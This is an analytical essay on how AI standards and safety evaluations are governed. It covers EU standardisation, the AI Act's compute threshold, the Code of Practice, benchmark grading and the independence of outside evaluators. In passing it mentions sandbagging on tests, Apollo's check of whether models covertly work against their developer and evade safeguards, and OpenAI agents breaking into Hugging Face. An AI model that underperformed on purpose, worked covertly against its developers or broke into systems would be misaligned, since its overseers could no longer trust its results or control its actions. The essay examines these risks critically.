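CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and for decades people had to pay to read rules that had legal effect. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that the Commission had to disclose the standards. The court had already held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and it now concluded that citizens' interest in knowing the law outweighed the commercial interests.

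The judgment covers finished standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, notes that the court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't apply to drafting, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. A job applicant will be able to read the accuracy rule once it has legal effect, but may never find out who proposed it or which alternatives the committee rejected.

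Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that sells AI systems, and much of the expertise. That is a good objection to banning companies, as the Hydrolevel case also suggested, but publishing members' employers would not exclude anyone. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency around the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed a new law covering all standardisation. According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), the proposal includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements, but the EU's legislators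 have yet to agree to it.

### A late committee and a later law

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. The first to gain legal effect was EN 18286:2026, on quality management, according to the November 2026 *Horizon Scanner*, a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox. A company that follows this standard is presumed to comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy for hiring software.

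The requirements for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, partly because the standards weren't ready. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, 2 August 2028. A committee with no power to amend the Act therefore affected when it applies. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately delaying the standards, but they offered no proof, and the work was difficult in any case.

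Companies also need at least 12 months to adapt once a standard exists, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) estimate in *Making digital regulation work*. Kilian runs an AI testing company, which has an interest in how demanding the rules are. EN 18286 arrived about a year before the first deadline, so standards published later will leave most companies less than 12 months.

### Technical detail or political choice

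Supporters of standards usually argue that engineers know more than legislators about testing software and can update a technical document faster than a parliament can amend a law. The Commission makes the argument about expertise and adds that companies are the main users of the standards. The argument about speed looks weaker after three and a half years, though a parliament might have taken just as long to agree on a definition of accuracy.

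Before the law passed, Veale and Borgesius (2021) argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies, which had little experience of fundamental rights and gave the people affected little say. JTC 21's official scope, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, supports their description because it includes underpinning EU "principles, and values" as well as legislation.

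Elected governments keep some control. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one it has cited. If the standards prove inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", though in February it had no plans to. These powers worked against ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard contradicted the Act's definition of risk. They are less useful where the Act is vague. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content so long as the standard meets the law's aims, and both the 87% rule and the 80% rule could plausibly meet them. Dyson got a vacuum cleaner test annulled because the underlying directive referred to actual conditions of use. A court would have much less to compare a test with where the Act says "appropriate".

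### A threshold counted in operations

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the legislators set a numerical threshold in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. Its developer then has extra duties, including testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents.

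Engineers usually estimate the computation with the formula

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of text used in training. Each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters reaches 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations after 8 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ after 10 trillion.

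A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, without anyone having to agree on what intelligence is. But computation is an input, like cylinder width in the British car tax, and developers are learning to get more from it. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open models when it came out in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Computation used while answering questions doesn't count toward the threshold, although it can improve the answers considerably.

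The Act allows for some of this. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold using other criteria, including benchmark results and the number of users. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. A 60-member scientific panel will advise on how to classify and evaluate models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether any developer has stopped training early to stay under the threshold, since many don't publish their figures.

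### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act requires developers of models above the threshold to evaluate them with "standardised protocols", but CEN and CENELEC have not produced any for these models. In the meantime, developers can rely on a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, whereas following a harmonised standard or the Commission's own common specifications would.

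Independent chairs, most of them academics, led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. During the drafting, Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers had workshops with the chairs without other groups present. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

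Under the safety chapter, developers must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must use methods that are at least "state of the art", such as benchmarks, attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and trials of how much a model helps people with a task. Developers choose the tests and decide how much risk to accept, then explain both choices to the Commission's AI Office.

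Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a good deal while few organisations can do this work. It also gives developers little reason to help new evaluators get started, although some developers have since promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

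### AILuminate's five grades

Industry has also written safety tests without being asked by any government. MLCommons is a non-profit consortium with more than 125 members, including universities and companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It began with speed tests for AI hardware. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on how often they give unacceptable answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. The benchmark has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps hidden, and a group of AI models judges the answers.

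Most of the grades depend on a comparison with a reference system, which MLCommons built from the results of fairly small open models. The right-hand column below is based on the assumption that the reference system gives unacceptable answers 2% of the time.

| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
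| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

On this benchmark, a chatbot that fails 2.5% of the time is "good". If the reference models failed 1% of the time, it would be "fair", so whoever chooses those models strongly influences the grades. In the first results, models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft got "very good", OpenAI's GPT-4o got "good", and none got "excellent". The benchmark doesn't penalise a chatbot for refusing harmless requests, so one that refused everything would rank first. China's standard guards against this by including a bank of questions that a model must answer.

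AILuminate has no legal force, although a customer could write a minimum grade into a contract. MLCommons set a threshold for each grade while JTC 21 was still arguing over management systems. MLCommons could move faster partly because it didn't need national delegations to agree, or a definition of harm that would hold up in court.

### Are evaluations standards?

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that companies and governments claim the authority of standards for tests that haven't earned it. It describes standards as technical and based on consensus among subject experts, often reached through a recognised body. In other industries, an evaluation checks whether a product meets an agreed standard, but in AI the evaluation comes first and is then used as the standard. Because new benchmarks appear constantly and there is little agreement on which to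 use, a company can pick the ones that suit it. The Code of Practice fits this description fairly well, because it asks for state-of-the-art tests under a law that calls for standardised ones.

They also argue that writing a test makes a company look like an authority on its subject. OpenAI presents its evaluations as evidence of leadership on child safety, bias and elections, where other people have more experience. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate that the testing of AI was in its infancy and needed funding. Abdu and Jacobs treat this as a way to delay regulation and keep technical experts at the centre of it. That reading is more debatable, because Amodei's statement was true, even if it may also have served those purposes.

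Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, who work for the European Commission's research service and have no model to sell, reach a similar view in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* They reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the problems into nine groups, including poor documentation, doubtful construct validity and gaming. They note that some safety benchmarks mostly track a model's general ability. This problem also affects the bias test BBQ. They want regulators to examine benchmarks as closely as models. Because they deliberately collected papers critical of benchmarks, the review is a good guide to how benchmarks fail, but not to how often.

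One problem is sandbagging, in which a developer makes a model do worse on a test than it could. This would be pointless on a leaderboard, but under the AI Act a developer may have a reason to want a low score, because a high one can help the Commission place a model in the stricter category even if it is below the computing threshold.

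## Independent evaluators: who pays them, who admits them and who can dismiss them

An independent evaluator is a body that can choose its methods and publish its findings without undue influence from the developer it assesses. Someone who can read the training records and question the engineers can most easily catch a developer that makes its own model underperform on a safety test, but only the developer can grant that access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described outside evaluators as working without uniform rules, in a lopsided relationship with the companies and with possible conflicts of interest.

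### What an unwelcome finding costs

An evaluator that hopes to come back has something to lose by criticising its host. Its expected loss is

(chance of return after a mild report − chance of return after a harsh one) × value of the next engagement.

An evaluator has an incentive to write a mild report if a harsh one would make the developer less likely to invite it back. Suppose the chance of a second invitation is 90% after a mild report and 50% after a harsh one. If the invitation is worth 10 units to the evaluator, a harsh report means an expected loss of 4 units. For credit rating agencies, the value was a fee, but access to models matters too. Even a non-profit that refuses all fees can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

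This loss can arise even if the developer threatens no one. Evaluators also have a reason to be tough, since donors and readers have little use for an evaluator that approves of everything. A ban on fees makes the next engagement less valuable but doesn't change the gap between the two chances. Closing that gap requires someone other than the developer to decide which evaluators return.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

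The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for calling a particular evaluation independent. Under AEF-1, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally should see its internal workings. They must also have enough computing power for repeated and exploratory testing, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

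The standard also bars the company being assessed from exercising "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", as quoted in Bak-Coleman (2026), *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings and any project staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor.

On 18 September 2026 the Forum published an open letter that goes further, signed by more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to give embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for a time, the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Under its conditions, no developer should own or govern an evaluator, do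 other significant business with it, or pay it a reward that depends on its findings. An ordinary fee is therefore acceptable.

Under the letter's conditions, evaluators publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. Developers may remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Developers should also bring in several organisations, let them explain where they disagree, and protect them from lawsuits or loss of funding after an unflattering report. This protection addresses the cost in the formula above.

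Some signatories work for organisations that stand to receive these appointments, so they have an interest in more of them being made. But the conditions would rule out some profitable arrangements, such as selling consulting services to a company while assessing it.

### From a pledge to four contracts

The letter responded to earlier promises. On 12 September Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. According to thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators were promised employee-level access.

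OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, and Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers. Transluce builds tools for examining model behaviour. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
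| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
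| Goodfire | Monitor training and help with debugging and alignment | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo code, datasets, training results and access to intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

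Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain how any redactions affect them. It can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it, such as that a safeguard was off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, for example from system logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's faulty memory, but it also lets the company keep some true statements out of the report.

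METR decides what to search for and which experiments to run, but OpenAI selected the training run. If a model misbehaved outside that run, METR may never examine the evidence. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, depended on further agreement on its scope.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for approving individual team members in many cases and setting different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected to the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised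 them employee-like access.

thezvi considers the four organisations good choices and their work valuable, but thinks the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to the company's internal messages on Slack, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents this as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge it had signed in September. That accord is easier to satisfy, because it promises an outside assessment without promising employee-level access.

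The number of evaluators and the time they get are also part of the terms, because a small team may miss what matters even with complete access to a company's records. After OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had two days at OpenAI at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

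### METR's report on Anthropic

METR spent about 11 weeks that autumn studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It received internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the project began well before the September pledge and was separate from it.

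METR accepts no payment for such work and is funded by donations. However, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies give METR free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If METR lost a developer's goodwill, it could therefore lose resources for its other work as well as the next evaluation.

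The results appeared on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. METR concluded that the rate at which Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks had about doubled in a year, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about some of the estimates.

Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.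 This is a plausible safety reason and also a good commercial one, and readers without the evidence can't tell how much each contributed to a particular redaction.

METR also disagreed publicly with part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which assessed the dangers of automated research by Anthropic's models of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer has little to gain from such a statement, since it raises the question of whether the developer should have acted sooner.

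### Bak-Coleman's critique

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that members of the AI Evaluator Forum deserve to be called independent. He traces how wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, some of which support the evaluators. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member organisation, for example, used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Many of the member organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI.

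Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assess oil companies. The comparison is useful for judging appearances but less useful for predicting which way an evaluator will lean, because donors worried about catastrophe may prefer alarming findings even if they own shares in a developer. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs, and he answers that public trust depends on the structure as well as on intentions.

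People involved in the Forum responded to his first article by pointing him to AEF-1. In his second article, he identifies several gaps in its wording. The checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they did so last year or have a job offer for next month. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

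The most serious example comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer fits the question, which covers only current work. METR itself disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman relies on that disclosure, so the case supports his criticism of the checklist better than it supports a suspicion of concealment.

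METR's conflict-of-interest policy uses a broader test than AEF-1. In the passage Bak-Coleman quotes, staff must write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person contributed, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders would probably trust an assessment less if one of its authors might soon work for the company. METR may reasonably answer that a large team can limit one member's influence, but under this policy METR itself is the first to judge how an outsider would react.

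Nothing published shows that the job talks changed the findings. The most relevant evidence suggests they did not, since METR thought an early-warning threshold might have been crossed and revealed how heavily Anthropic had redacted the report. The finding of faster progress is harder to interpret because it worries people who fear runaway AI development but could please investors in a company about to sell shares. Readers could not tell from the text whether an evaluator hoping for a job had reported it sincerely or because it suited the company.

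Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. If Anthropic still holds the stake, one of Goodfire's owners would benefit from bad news about OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require disclosure of the stake but would not bar the arrangement, because its ban on control covers only the company being assessed. He adds that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

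Goodfire also has a reason to please OpenAI. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Thezvi thinks the assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug training runs while also being presented as an assessor, so it may later have to judge models it helped fix. Financial auditors face restrictions on consulting for the same reason.

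Bak-Coleman gives two more cases in which the checklist's question did not cover an evaluator's earlier work for OpenAI. One researcher had left the company before contributing to a METR report that covered it. Another had consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report on GPT-4o. Former insiders often know where to look for problems, so excluding them could make an evaluation worse. Readers still need to know about such ties, and asking about the previous four years would have revealed recent ones like these with almost no extra effort.

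Showing that such ties change findings would require comparing many evaluations of similar models by teams with and without those ties. In medicine, a Cochrane review that Bak-Coleman links to found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results more often than other studies did. There have been too few in-depth assessments of AI, and their terms have differed too much, for a similar comparison.

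### Deciding the test and controlling its resources

An evaluator with no ties to any developer may still depend on someone else's computers. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, the power to decide what a test covers and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, control over the computing power, data, money and model access the test needs. They also distinguish people who set a test's framework, such as its categories of harm and automatic graders, from people who contribute tasks or translations within it.

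They applied this to twelve African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. In four, outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design. In five, African teams led the design but did not control what they would need to run or continue the evaluation. In the other three, they led the design and controlled at least part of the resources.

Only two projects reached what Adan and colleagues call high independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a charitable grant to pay for computing. A South African team working on SAfriSenti used university hardware and some rented computing, and volunteers labelled the data. Teams with design authority but little control over resources never got beyond partial independence. The researchers acknowledge that their definitions partly produce this result, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part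 of independence.

The computing required was not always expensive. Sunbird's main study took about 20 hours of processor time. Another project, led from Barcelona, tested software on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and needed only one consumer-grade graphics card. Ten African clinicians and researchers received credit as co-authors for collecting images, but none had a documented role in the design or analysis, and free hardware would not have changed that.

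Their treatment of philanthropic grants also matters for the argument about the AI Evaluator Forum. They count a grant as money the evaluator controls, because the donor can't normally withdraw it during the funded period. Free credits from a technology company give only partial control. Bak-Coleman would want to know where the donor's fortune came from. A grant can protect an evaluator that angers its host during the funded period, but the evaluator can still depend on the donor's opinion when the grant ends.

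To see whether the pattern came from poverty, Adan and colleagues also examined joint tests by a network of government institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). The researchers coded each institute's part in a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025.

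The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's role grew. In February, Kenya labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July, its staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added risks important in Kenya to the test. But a lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The automatic grader was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan researchers had no control over it, though they were well placed to notice its errors in Kiswahili.

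Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because Canada also has no record of running models in any of the three tests. The published reports don't show whether either country chose its role. Dividing the work can save ten institutes from duplicating a lot of effort. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. Kenya could then repeat its fraud tasks on the next model without waiting for another joint exercise.

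### Private regulators

A government could instead require developers to hire an evaluator it has approved. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of harm, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must buy regulation from one of these firms. The firms compete to find better methods, while the government monitors their results and can withdraw their licences.

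Hadfield and Clark think private firms could pay for technical talent and respond to new systems faster than a ministry can write rules. Under their proposal, elected officials would still choose the goals. Fortune (2026) published a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would have outside experts evaluate developers' safety frameworks. The article argues that the bill would create a market for verification and draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, moving some expertise out of the AI companies.

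The weakness is that developers choose among the regulators, as bond issuers chose among rating agencies. A government can correct this only if it can tell a lax regulator from a good one. That is feasible for common harms such as fraud, where losses appear every month. But if a careless regulator allows a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of none in ten years is about 90% (0.99¹⁰), so its record will probably look perfect. For rare dangers, the government would have to inspect the regulator's methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from the regulators.

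A version of the idea reached the California Senate in 2025 as SB 813. The bill's early form would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certification would have been voluntary, unlike in Hadfield and Clark's scheme. The legal benefit would also have made lenient certifiers more attractive to developers. AB 1405, introduced in the state Assembly the same year, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and giving the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

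California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is more modest. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far such assessors were involved, but they don't have to hire any.

The White House accord goes further on paper. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it in late September 2026. NPR reports that they agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The accord has no legal force and no government regulation behind it, so each company can decide whom to hire and on what terms. OpenAI's four agreements show how much those terms can vary even within one company.

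Badly designed requirements could do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that an assessment system might overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. The early version of SB 813 is an example of the second danger. It would have made it harder for an injured person to win a case against a certified developer, even if the certifier had asked the wrong questions.

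### Randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who hires the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one.

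For the second group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors who reported more accurately earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms audited plants under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement wasn't only due to hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

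Random assignment gives an auditor the same chance of future work whatever it reports, so the cost of a harsh finding in the earlier formula falls to zero. The repeated measurements add a cost for a false finding. But the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and checks together, so its results don't isolate the effect of random assignment.

Auditing was also easier in Gujarat than it is in AI. Gujarat had a legal limit, standard instruments and a regulator that could punish violations, and a second technician could measure the same chimney a few weeks later. An evaluator testing whether an AI model might deceive its developer has no agreed instrument and no limit to compare the results with. A second team could still repeat some of the first team's tests on a stored copy of the same model, which would catch careless or dishonest testing but not a mistake in the method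 both teams used.

### Four ways to arrange an evaluation

The table compares the main designs. The entries for embedded assessors follow OpenAI's agreements, and the last row describes a fund that assigns evaluators at random, as in Gujarat.

| Design | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the criteria | Who publishes | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-paid auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer and auditor, by contract | Whoever the contract allows | Developer |
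| Embedded assessor | Developer | Varies; METR takes no fee | Assessor, within a scope the developer agrees to | Assessor, after redactions | Developer, by not renewing |
| State institute | Government | Taxpayers | Institute or ministers | Institute, if ministers allow it | Developer, unless a law compels access; ministers can also stop the work |
| Pooled fund with random assignment | Fund, by lot | All developers, or a levy | Fund or regulator | Evaluator, under the fund's rules | Developer, unless the fund's rules or a law prevent it |

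An auditor paid by the developer is the quickest to arrange. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how its members use assessments by such auditors (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). It treats them as a possible addition to internal assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to use them. Paying for a test can also give a developer privileges, as OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath did.

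State institutes don't need a developer's money, but most need the developer's cooperation to see a model before release. They also answer to politicians, as the American testing unit CAISI does. A government institute with a legal right of access would be much stronger than one that relies on developers' permission, provided the law also protected its right to publish.

An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a common AI Assessment Fund, paid for by the leading developers, because charitable funding is unpredictable and too small. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial money. The fund would stop an evaluator from depending on one company, but developers who also governed it could still favour evaluators that none of them disliked. A board chosen by others, or a lottery, would deal with that problem, but a developer could still refuse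 to admit an evaluator.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators, and stricter conflict-of-interest rules reduce their number. Suppose ten teams can assess a leading model. If four include someone who worked for a developer in the past four years and two others have a developer among their investors, only four teams remain, and they would deal with the same companies repeatedly. A fund could let conflicted experts advise without voting on the conclusions, as the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology do when they write medical guidelines. It could also spend part of its money on training new teams, since developers that prefer familiar assessors have little reason to pay for that training.
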